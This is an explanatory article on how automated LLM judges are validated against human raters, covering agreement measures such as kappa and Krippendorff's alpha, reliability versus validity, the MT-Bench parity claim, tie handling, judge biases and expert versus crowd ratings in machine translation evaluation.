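# Human raters as the reference for judging automated LLM evaluators

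## How an automated evaluator is checked against people

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares outputs in place of a person. Some engineers call it an autograder or a model-based grader. The outputs mostly come from other language models and include chatbot answers, summaries, translations and code. Companies use judges to decide which version of a model to release, researchers use them to produce experimental results, and safety teams use them to count how often a model does something it shouldn't. Those figures are only as good as the judge. The usual evidence that a judge is good is that its verdicts match those of a panel of people who rated some of the same material.

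*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge as a model that joins an input (the thing to grade) to a context (usually a prompt) and generates an evaluation. The prompt contains the instructions and often a rubric, which is the written criteria for grading. Depending on the prompt, the judge gives a score, a label or a comparison. A score is a number, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. A label is a category, often just yes or no, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. For a comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some comparison prompts allow a tie, and a few separate ties between two good answers from ties between two bad ones.

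Language models appeal as judges mostly because of their low cost. Gu and colleagues describe two options that evaluators had before. Experts could read everything, which was thorough but expensive, hard to scale and not always consistent. Or a formula such as BLEU (for translations) or ROUGE (for summaries) could count the words that a text shared with a prewritten reference text. The formulas were fast and gave the same result every time, but they scored good paraphrases badly because the words were different. A language model can recognise a paraphrase and judge thousands of items in an afternoon. But nobody can inspect how it reached a verdict the way they can inspect a word count, so its reliability has to be established mostly by comparing its verdicts with people's.

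### The validation study

Suppose a shop's chatbot has answered 20,000 questions about refunds, and the shop wants to know how many answers state its policy correctly. People won't read all 20,000, but they can read a few. A validation study uses those few to decide whether an automated judge can evaluate the rest.

The shop first draws a sample, say 100 answers. If the draw is random, the results apply to all 20,000 answers, within sampling error. But if one answer in 500 contains an especially serious mistake, a random 100 will probably miss it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for people who build judges, recommends mixing random cases with deliberately hard ones, such as items on which raters disagree. Agreement on this mixture doesn't estimate agreement on all 20,000 answers, so it makes sense to report the two parts separately.

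Next, people rate the 100 answers. Each rater gets the same instructions and response options that the judge will get, and ideally several raters rate each answer separately. Careful studies also use blinding, which means hiding from raters the judge's verdict, the other raters' verdicts and the name of the system that produced the answer. A rater who has seen the judge's verdict may lean towards it, which would inflate the measured agreement between them.

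Those several ratings have to be reduced to one reference label, which the study compares with the judge's verdict. The simplest method is to pool them, using a majority vote for categories and a mean or median for scores. The alternative is adjudication, in which raters discuss their disagreements or a further rater settles them. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that reducing the ratings to one label assumes each item has a single correct rating. An answer that gives the right deadline but leaves out a minor exception might reasonably count as correct or as incorrect. A rater who finds both verdicts defensible still has to choose one, and the pooled label doesn't show that the rater could have chosen the other.

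The shop then runs the judge on the same 100 answers and computes how closely its verdicts match the reference labels. In practice, this happens many times. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a tuning phase in which builders try different models and prompts before settling on a final version. If the builders tune against the same 100 labels on which they later report agreement, the reported figure will tend to be too high, because they chose the model and prompt to match those labels.

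*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of what chatbots do when a user disagrees with them, used an automated judge to label a set of responses too large to annotate by hand. To check the judge, the researchers used a human-labelled sample of 320 responses. A second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first annotator's labels or the judge's. The researchers could then calculate judge–human agreement (how closely the judge matches the people) separately from human–human agreement (how closely the people match one another).

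The earlier steps are done to prepare for that last one. Once the agreement figure looks high enough, the shop's judge grades the other 19,900 answers alone, and no person sees its mistakes.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. Many widely quoted figures use this measure, including the 80% agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4 and people that helped make LLM judges popular. For comparisons between two answers, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) follows an earlier convention and leaves out items that people called ties, so the percentage is calculated from fewer items.

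Percentage agreement is a poor measure when one verdict is much more common than the other. If people pass 90 of the shop's 100 answers and fail 10, a Judge A that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but misses every answer they failed.

Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of answers on which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected if they gave verdicts independently, each keeping their own pass rate. The people pass 90% of answers and judge A passes 100%, so by chance both would pass an answer 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90 of the time, and both would fail it 0.10 × 0 = 0 of the time. That makes $p_e$ = 0.90, the same as $p_o$, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa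 means less agreement than expected by chance.

Judge B also agrees with the people on 90 answers. It fails 10 answers, including 5 of the 10 that people failed. Chance agreement is now 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Macro F1 separates the two judges by another route. For any one class, such as "met" (the answer satisfies the criterion), the F1 score is

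$$F1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* counts the items that both the judge and the people put in the class, *FP* the items that only the judge put there, and *FN* the items that only the people put there. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes:

$$\text{Macro } F1 = \frac{F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

Judge A's F1 scores are 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which average to 0.47. Judge B's are 0.94 and 0.50, which average to 0.72. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, shows why percentage agreement hides this difference. Percentage agreement is also an average of the two F1 scores, but it weights each class by how often the raters use it. When failures are rare, agreement about them has little effect on the percentage.

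Kappa in its basic form handles two raters and unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, allows missing ratings and can account for ordered scales, where 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. It is defined as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. To estimate chance, alpha uses one pass rate pooled from all the ratings, whereas Cohen's kappa uses a separate rate for each rater. This is why judge A's alpha is slightly below zero.

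| Measure | Judge A: passes everything | Judge B: fails 10, of which people failed 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

With more than two raters, a study has to define "agreement". If two people pass an answer and a third fails it, they disagree under a unanimity rule and agree under a majority rule, while only one of the three pairs of raters agrees. Averaging over pairs is the most common approach, according to Vanbelle and colleagues, but a reader has to check which rule a study used.

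For scores, an exact match is often too strict a test, and many studies use rank correlation instead. Spearman's coefficient, a common choice, measures how closely the order of the items by human score matches their order by the judge's score, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). It does not depend on how high the scores are, so a judge that gives every answer exactly one point more than people do has a rank correlation of 1 and a percentage agreement of 0. The extra point does not matter if the shop only wants to know which of two chatbots is better, but it does if the shop has promised to withdraw every answer that scores below 3.

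A widely used scale for interpreting kappa calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but the statisticians who proposed it based these boundaries on their own opinion. Kappa also depends on the mix of passed and failed answers. Judge B made 10 mistakes on the 100 answers and has a kappa of 0.44. If people had passed 50 of the answers, a judge with 10 mistakes, five in each direction, would have a kappa of 0.80. This makes kappas from different sets of items hard to compare. It is better to compare the judge with how well people do on the same items, using either human–human agreement or a held-out human baseline, in which one person is scored the same way as the judge, against the pooled ratings of the other raters.

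It also depends on what the judge is for. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish filtering, where the judge accepts or rejects each item, from estimating prevalence, where only the overall rate matters. Judge B fails 10 answers in 100, as many as the people do, so it would give the shop the right failure rate, but as a filter it would let half of the bad answers through.

### Reliability and validity

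All of these measures compare verdicts with other verdicts, not with the refund policy. Measurement theory, which social scientists developed for quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy, distinguishes reliability from validity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) explains reliability as whether a second measurement would give the same result, and validity as whether the result is correct. Here, a panel is reliable if its members agree with one another, and valid if they are right about what the evaluation is supposed to measure.

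Raters on a panel can easily agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose the shop's instructions to raters describe last year's refund policy. Three conscientious raters will follow them, agree with one another, and be wrong about the same answers. A judge that works from the same instructions will agree with all three. Less obvious versions are probably more common. Harvey and colleagues mention raters who share a flawed assumption, or who all read an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Statistical corrections for rater noise don't help. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, argues that they can make the estimate of whatever a panel is measuring more precise but cannot establish that the panel is measuring the right thing.

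The same gap exists on the judge's side. Running a judge twice on the same items tests its stability, but Norman and colleagues observe that a judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would score perfectly. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets a harder test, in which the verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change when a small edit alters that quality. For the shop, the verdict should stay the same if "30 days" is rewritten as "thirty days" but change if it is rewritten as "60 days".

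Reliability still matters, because if raters cannot agree with one another, an evaluator's agreement with any one of them, or with their average, is weak evidence of anything. But reliability is easier to measure than validity, and researchers tend to use it as a substitute.

The term "gold standard" makes it easier to mistake agreement with raters for correctness. Researchers often use it, or "ground truth", for whatever reference labels they have. Harvey and colleagues describe a slightly more careful usage, in which "gold labels" often come from experts and "silver labels" from pooling several annotations, typically by majority. They add that if the truth about every item were available, nobody would need to annotate anything. Calling a panel's labels gold implies that they are right, but a high agreement figure shows only that the judge reproduces them. For some tasks, it is safe to assume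 the labels are right. Three fluent readers who agree that a word is misspelled, for example, are almost certainly correct. But when raters judge whether a reply to a distressed person was good, the claim that their labels are right needs support beyond the agreement figure, such as evidence about what the raters knew or what happened to people who received similar replies.

A judge's validity also depends on what it is used for. A judge that agrees closely with experts on news summaries may do badly on summaries of medical records. Chehbouni and colleagues criticize researchers for often treating a judge as validated by earlier studies without checking it again in a new setting.

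### Who is on the panel

Narayanan argues more broadly that agreement is a property of the judge and the panel together. The agreement figure can change if the people or the items change, even when the judge stays the same. Readers of a validation study therefore need to know the panel's expertise, its coverage, and its overlap with the people who created the evaluation.

Expertise means how much the raters know about the subject and about how to rate it. A rater who cannot recognise an error will pass it, so an automated judge will look accurate if it also misses the error and wrong if it catches it.

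Coverage means which items the panel rated, how many raters saw each one, and how well those items represent what the judge will grade. A judge may match people on the ordinary items that fill a small sample but fail on rarer or harder ones that no rater saw. The samples can be very small. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how researchers check such measurements, gives the example of human labels for 50 out of 68,000 posts.

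Overlap occurs when the people who supply the human ratings also wrote the test items, the rubric, the judge's instructions or the system under test. These creator-raters know what they meant the rubric to say, so they may agree with a judge that follows their instructions where an outsider reading the same words would not. They can also change the rubric. Chehbouni and colleagues include in their checklist whether the criteria changed after tuning. This should be answered whenever the raters and creators are the same people, because someone who rewrites a criterion after seeing where the judge disagreed, and then rates the items again, can raise the agreement figure without making any verdict more correct.

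## MT-Bench and the claim that a model agrees with people as well as people do

Researchers who validate an LLM judge often compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. If the two rates are close, they conclude that the judge can stand in for a person. This argument spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A month earlier, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) had compared simulated annotators with the majority vote of three people and found 65% agreement, against 66% for a held-out human. But later work mostly cites the numbers from Zheng and colleagues, and sometimes reuses them.

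### Questions, raters and votes

Zheng and colleagues wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, which multiple-choice tests don't cover. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities, and called the set MT-Bench. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a small model with no training as an assistant. The team had built one of them, Vicuna-13B.

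The panel had 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. They signed up through an application form and earned $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they expected graduate students to be more skilled than average crowd workers, which is a claim about general ability. Questions were assigned at random, so a literature student could get a coding problem. But raters could skip up to five questions, and they could see a reference solution for some of the maths and reasoning questions.

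Raters saw two anonymous answers and picked the better one or declared a tie, first for the opening question and then for the follow-up. This produced about 3,000 votes. For the opening question, 1,343 votes cover 821 pairs of answers, or about 1.6 votes per pair. Agreement between humans can be measured only on pairs that at least two people rated.

GPT-4 received almost the same instructions. Because it tended to favour whichever answer came first, the researchers ran it twice on each pair, swapping the order the second time, and counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times. If the verdict flipped, they recorded a tie.

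When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the rater then saw GPT-4's explanation and was asked whether it was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. Zheng and colleagues take this to suggest that GPT-4 can help people judge better. It could also mean that people give way to a fluent explanation, since no rater saw the reasons of another person who disagreed, for comparison. Raters voted on each item before seeing GPT-4's explanation of it, so that vote was still blind, but reading several explanations may have changed how they judged later questions.

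The authors also voted, and kept their votes separate from the panel's. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the authors on 92% of first-turn votes and with the panel on 85%. The authors were creator-raters, having written both the questions and GPT-4's instructions, so one would expect a gap in this direction. But the gap rests on only 201 votes and narrows to three points on the second turn.

A second set of votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and choose the better reply. On 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 64% of the time when ties were included and 87% when they were excluded. Visitors voted on their own conversations, so agreement between people could not be measured, and the comparison between GPT-4–human and human–human agreement depends on MT-Bench alone.

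### What ties do to the figure

The "over 80%" leaves out every comparison that either side called a tie. With ties counted as a third verdict, the results on MT-Bench look like this:

| | Two people | GPT-4 comparing two answers, with a person | GPT-4 scoring each answer separately, with a person | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties counted | 63% | 66% | 60% | 33% |
| First turn, ties dropped | 81% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
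| Second turn, ties counted | 67% | 66% | 59% | 33% |
| Second turn, ties dropped | 82% | 85% | 84% | 50% |

Dropping ties raises GPT-4's agreement with people by 19 points when it compares answers, and people's agreement with each other by 15 to 18 points. Part of the increase is automatic, because chance agreement is more likely with two possible verdicts than with three. The rest comes from removing ties, on which agreement was poor. On the first turn, GPT-4 and a person agreed on about 886 of 1,343 votes. Without ties, they agreed on about 730 of 859. They therefore agreed on about 156 of the 484 votes where at least one of them had a tie, or 32%. The same calculation for two people gives 27%.

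The number of ties also depends on the instructions. Raters on the panel saw an on-screen instruction to use the tie button "sparsely", while GPT-4's prompt offered a tie without that warning. Many of GPT-4's ties were cases where its verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Dropping ties removes these inconsistencies from GPT-4's record, but the human raters' equivalent inconsistencies stayed in because nobody showed them the same pair in both orders.

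Ties are also most common where a judge is most useful. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that people declare more ties when two models are close in quality, with a median tie rate of 21% among the closest pairs, and concluded that discarding ties gives best-case estimates. With ties excluded, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. A developer choosing between two versions of the same chatbot is usually comparing closely matched models, where agreement is closer to 70%.

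Later LLM judges may hardly use the tie option. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn Arena comparisons ties. It picked the opposite winner from the human voter in 1,102 cases, while a method that checks each answer for key facts did so in 817.

The published MT-Bench scores come from separate scoring, in which GPT-4 gives each answer a mark out of 10. In that column, with ties counted, GPT-4's agreement with humans is three percentage points lower than human–human agreement on the first turn and eight points lower on the second. Zheng and colleagues chose this method because it is cheaper and simpler when there are many models to compare.

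### The parity argument

The argument is roughly that, because people disagree about which answer is better, it would be unfair to expect a judge to match them perfectly. If the judge agrees with a person as often as a second person would, then on this view it can replace the second person without loss and grade as many answers as anyone likes. One attraction of this reasoning is that nobody has to establish which answers really are better.

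Papers now routinely claim that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable chatbot behaviour, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and people and 0.76 between people, and concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a looser test, which only requires the judge's kappa to fall within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. On one of its three criteria, the judge's kappa was 0.82 and the pairs ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, so the judge matched the pair of experts who agreed least.

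Two similar agreement rates are not enough to support the conclusion, however, because the panel's judgments must also be worth matching. Narayanan compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two panels. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers, although each panel's pooled ratings were reliable. A researcher with only one of these panels could not have known how well the judge's scores would correlate with the other's ratings.

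The panel's verdicts also have to be valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual check as a form of convergent validity, in which people trust a new measure because it correlates with an established one. This only works if someone has validated the established measure. The paper notes that human evaluations of text often have vague criteria and instructions, which raters interpret differently.

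The claim also assumes, less obviously, that the judge disagrees with people in the same way that people disagree with each other. Pooling ratings from five people cancels out some of their individual quirks, but a single judge applies the same quirks to every item. *DSArena* (2026) collected people's votes on the work of data science agents and gave 500 of the comparisons to three recent judges, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. All three agreed with people 66% to 67% of the time. Compared with people, the judges favoured agents that had made more tool calls and produced more files, and gave less weight to the number of figures and the length of the report. Their rankings of the agents correlated only weakly to moderately with the ranking from human votes, whereas random disagreement would mostly have averaged out given enough votes.

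The result may not carry over to other material. *MindTailor* (2026), a system for personalised emotional support, uses the 63% and 81% human–human figures from MT-Bench as the reference point for its own judges. Those figures measure agreement among graduate students comparing answers on subjects such as maths and travel writing. People rating replies to someone in distress might agree much more or much less.

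Agreement between two people may be too low a standard, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. They propose a stricter one, the rate at which a person agrees with the panel's majority, and treat it as the highest agreement GPT-4 could achieve. On the first turn, with ties counted, that rate is 81%, compared with GPT-4's 66%.

### The same benchmark with kappa

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The data included 2,391 comparisons with human votes from MT-Bench, 350 JudgeBench items labelled for objective correctness in subjects such as maths and coding, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They measured each judge's agreement with the labels and swapped the order of the answers to test for bias. For most of the judges, they also repeated the same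 items three to five times to test consistency.

On MT-Bench, the judges' exact match (percentage agreement, excluding human ties) ranged from 79% to 85%, while their Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa was 38.6 points lower than exact match on average, and at least 33 points lower for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement.

Chance can't account for all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 has an exact match of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.49. With ties left out, and each side winning about half the time, chance agreement would be about 0.50, which gives

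$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

The other 21 points most likely come from ties, which exact match omits and kappa includes as a third verdict. Norman and colleagues take chance agreement across three verdicts to be about one third. At that rate, a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.33 + 0.49 × 0.67, or about 66%, which is what GPT-4 scored in 2023 with ties counted.

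The low kappas don't show that judges agree with people less than people agree with each other, either. Norman and colleagues collected no new human ratings and give no human–human kappa for MT-Bench, but the same rough conversion turns the 63% and 67% agreement between two people into kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50. Judges therefore still roughly match people after the correction. This is less impressive than it was before the correction, because people agree only moderately with one another on this benchmark and a judge doesn't have to do very well to match them.

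The JudgeBench results damage the argument more. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 are less than one point apart in exact match, at 84% and 85%. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 96% and Llama 66%, and Llama's rank by kappa falls from fifth to twentieth out of 21. A judge can therefore pick the answers people like about as well as the best judges and still be poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so some newer judges may do better in normal use.

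Consistency was a poor guide to bias. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, with the highest test–retest reliability in the group (0.992). But the share of comparisons it awarded to the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge, and swapping the answers changed its verdict on 37% of JudgeBench items. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined consistency with bias, in a milder form. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share was only 0.2 points away from 50%.

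The newer judges showed less bias toward longer answers. Zheng and colleagues had padded 23 answers with reworded copies of the lists those answers contained, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded versions 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. For each of the 21 judges of 2026, the correlation between extra length and a favourable verdict was below 0.011. The two tests are different, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of the improvement, and Norman and colleagues limit their finding to the one comparison prompt they used.

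### Turning human disagreement into a pass mark

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA made parity a formal test. Their task was narrower than MT-Bench's. Each of 54 judges compared an answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The 1,994 items came from six question-answering datasets, and three people rated each item. With a reference answer, people agreed much better, with an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of raters.

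A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the mean of the three human scores, which 36 did. The researchers then averaged its kappas with each of the three people and computed

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of people. They call a judge "human-like" if *z* is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. By these rules, 23 judges were human-like and four super-consistent, so half of the 54 passed.

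Three raters make only three pairs, and a standard deviation from three numbers is a very rough estimate of how much people vary. Han and colleagues also recalculate the human baseline for each judge, so near the boundaries a judge can pass with a lower kappa than one that fails. Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754. The formula also makes it easier for a judge below the human average to pass when the pairs of people differ more in how well they agree, because that increases $\sigma_{\text{human}}$.

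Han and colleagues say that the super-consistent judges may be more reliable than individual people, or may ignore subtleties that lead careful people to disagree, and that their benchmark can't distinguish the two. The top judge, Mixtral-8x22B, was also one of the four models that wrote the answers, which is another reason to be careful about its first place.

The human baseline partly reflects how the raters were selected. They were professionals in North America with degrees and relevant expertise. After training on "golden standard" examples, they did a pilot of 350 tasks and needed 80% accuracy, presumably measured against an answer key, to move on to the real ones. This threshold is a sensible way to catch careless raters, but it also excludes careful raters who draw the line between partly and fully correct in a different place from whoever wrote the key. Those who remain agree with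 the key, and therefore largely with each other. Weekly evaluation sessions during the main work probably increased their agreement further.

Screening raters for agreement with the key makes the test harder in one respect, since a judge has to match people who agree unusually well. But it also changes what "human-like" means, because a judge that passes resembles people who were selected for agreeing with the key. That may be what a user wants when checking an answer against a reference. But if MT-Bench had admitted only raters who agreed with its authors about which travel blog was better, the threshold would have removed much of the disagreement the study was meant to measure.

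### Professional graders

OpenAI has used the same comparison more cautiously. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering, with tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. Graders with at least four years' experience in the occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, usually a model's against a human professional's, and each comparison took over an hour. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers built an automated grader on GPT-5 for the 220 tasks they published. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

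The 65.7% isn't comparable to GPT-4's 66% on MT-Bench, because Patwardhan and colleagues give half credit for ties. If one grader prefers the model's work and the other calls a tie, they score 0.5. A grader that called everything a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' lead over that 50% minimum.

The automated grader also agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's own more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. An overall agreement figure is therefore weak evidence that such a grader will work well on a company's newest model.

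The human side of this study was stronger than MT-Bench's. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues state that no author served as a grader and that trained experts wrote the automated grader's rubrics, which someone from the relevant occupation then reviewed. Even so, they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader couldn't grade them reliably, and they still recommend that human experts grade the rest.

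## Machine translation: professional translators or crowd workers as the reference

Machine translation researchers were arguing about who should rate translations long before anyone used a chatbot as a judge. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which systems translate the same texts and people rate the results. A companion contest tests automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, by how well they agree with those ratings. Poor ratings therefore lead to incorrect rankings of the systems and better results for metrics that make the same mistakes.

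This became a bigger problem as systems improved and their remaining errors got harder to spot. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft claimed parity with human translators on Chinese-to-English news, using ratings from bilingual crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) checked the claim with professional translators, who agreed with one another more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) added that raters who see one sentence at a time can't catch errors that only show up across sentences, such as a name spelled two ways in the same article.

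The largest test of the raters came from Google. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rate translations that WMT's raters had already scored in 2020. The test covered 1,418 segments (a sentence or so each) translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations. People wrote three of the German ones and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest. Six professionals worked on each language pair, with three of the six rating each segment. They saw whole documents but not the names of the systems.

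### Scoring a translation by its errors

The professionals didn't give an overall mark. They highlighted each error, put it in a category such as accuracy, fluency or style, and chose a severity. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral one is a matter of taste. The method adapts an existing framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Each error then costs a fixed number of points, so a lower score is better:

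| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

Suppose a Chinese sentence means "The clinic will close at noon on Friday because of the storm", and a system produces "The clinic will close at noon on Thursday because of storm ." One translator marks the wrong day as a major accuracy error (5 points), the missing "the" as a minor grammar error (1) and the stray space before the full stop as a minor punctuation error (0.1), totaling 6.1. A second translator marks only the day, for 5 points, and a third marks the day and the missing word, for 6. The segment's score is the average, 5.7. Lower scores are better, so a clumsy translation with the right day and three 1-point errors would rank higher, with a score of 3.

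The weights are partly a matter of choice. Freitag and colleagues fixed minor errors at 1 point, tried values from 1 to 10 for major errors, and settled on 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. That reason is statistical, and doesn't show that a major error, such as a wrong appointment date, harms a patient five times as much as a minor one, such as a missing article. But anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply different ones to the same marked errors, which isn't possible with a single overall score.

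### How the rankings changed

Freitag and colleagues also collected simple ratings from 0 to 6, from crowd workers and from a separate group of professionals. This gives four rankings of the same translations, shown here for some of them:

| Translation | Original WMT raters | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
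| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Online-B (machine) | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi (machine) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, by a wide margin. They gave the human translations into German between 0.75 and 1.41 penalty points per segment, against 2.02 for the best machine. Into English, the human translations received 3.43 and 3.62 points, against 5.03. The original raters had ranked one of the English human translations last of the nine they scored, and the German paraphrase last of ten. Linguists had written that paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as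 much as they could, so it was correct but far from literal. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate.

Expertise may not explain all of this, because several other things changed at the same time. WMT's raters for Chinese were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human one instead of reading the source. Its raters for German were a mix of researchers and translators rather than crowd workers. After quality control, an average of fewer than one rating per segment remained.

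The two middle columns come closer to isolating the effect of who the raters were, since crowd workers and professionals used the same scale. The crowd workers ranked the second English human translation seventh, while the professionals ranked it second. The crowd workers barely distinguished the German translations, with averages from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Professionals rated each segment three times and the crowd only once, but extra ratings mostly reduce noise and wouldn't be expected to spread the averages out like this. The two groups of professionals ranked the systems almost identically despite using different methods, but their scores on individual segments correlated only at about 0.5, so the method still matters for judging single translations.

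Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) later made a more direct case for expertise in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, by repeating WMT's procedure with better-qualified annotators. The procedure, error span annotation (ESA), is a lighter version of MQM in which raters mark errors and their severity without categorizing them, then give a score from 0 to 100. WMT's annotators spent a median of 34 seconds per segment and marked 0.65 errors, while the better-qualified ones spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. The extra marks aren't necessarily correct, and some of the difference may come from effort rather than skill. Still, a metric that flagged all 3.34 errors would seem far too sensitive if it were judged against the WMT annotators' labels.

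Professionals don't all agree either. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the harshest rater of the Chinese-to-English translations gave an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, though they rated similar amounts of each system's output.

### What a better reference did to the metrics

Freitag and colleagues then compared the same scores from the metrics entered in the 2020 contest with each set of ratings. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the professionals as the reference instead of WMT's raters, the average tau rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for German and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese, although the average Chinese result was not statistically significant.

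Almost every metric also predicted the professionals' ranking better than WMT's human raters did. The seven machine systems for German form 21 pairs. By the published ranks, WMT's raters put 14 of those pairs in the same order as the professionals. A tau of 0.64 corresponds to about 17 pairs in the same order.

An automated evaluator can therefore look poor because its reference is poor. A researcher who had only the WMT ratings would have blamed the metrics for disagreements that were largely the raters' mistakes. Predicting expert ratings better than non-experts do is also a fairly easy test, and some programs passed it before LLM judges existed.

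Using professional raters also changed which metrics looked better. On Chinese, overlap-counting formulas such as BLEU had an average tau of 0.51 with WMT's raters, well above the 0.31 for all metrics. With the professionals, their average fell to 0.34, below the 0.44 for all metrics. One plausible reason is that WMT's raters, like the formulas, compared each translation with a human reference, so both would tend to mark down a good translation that used different words.

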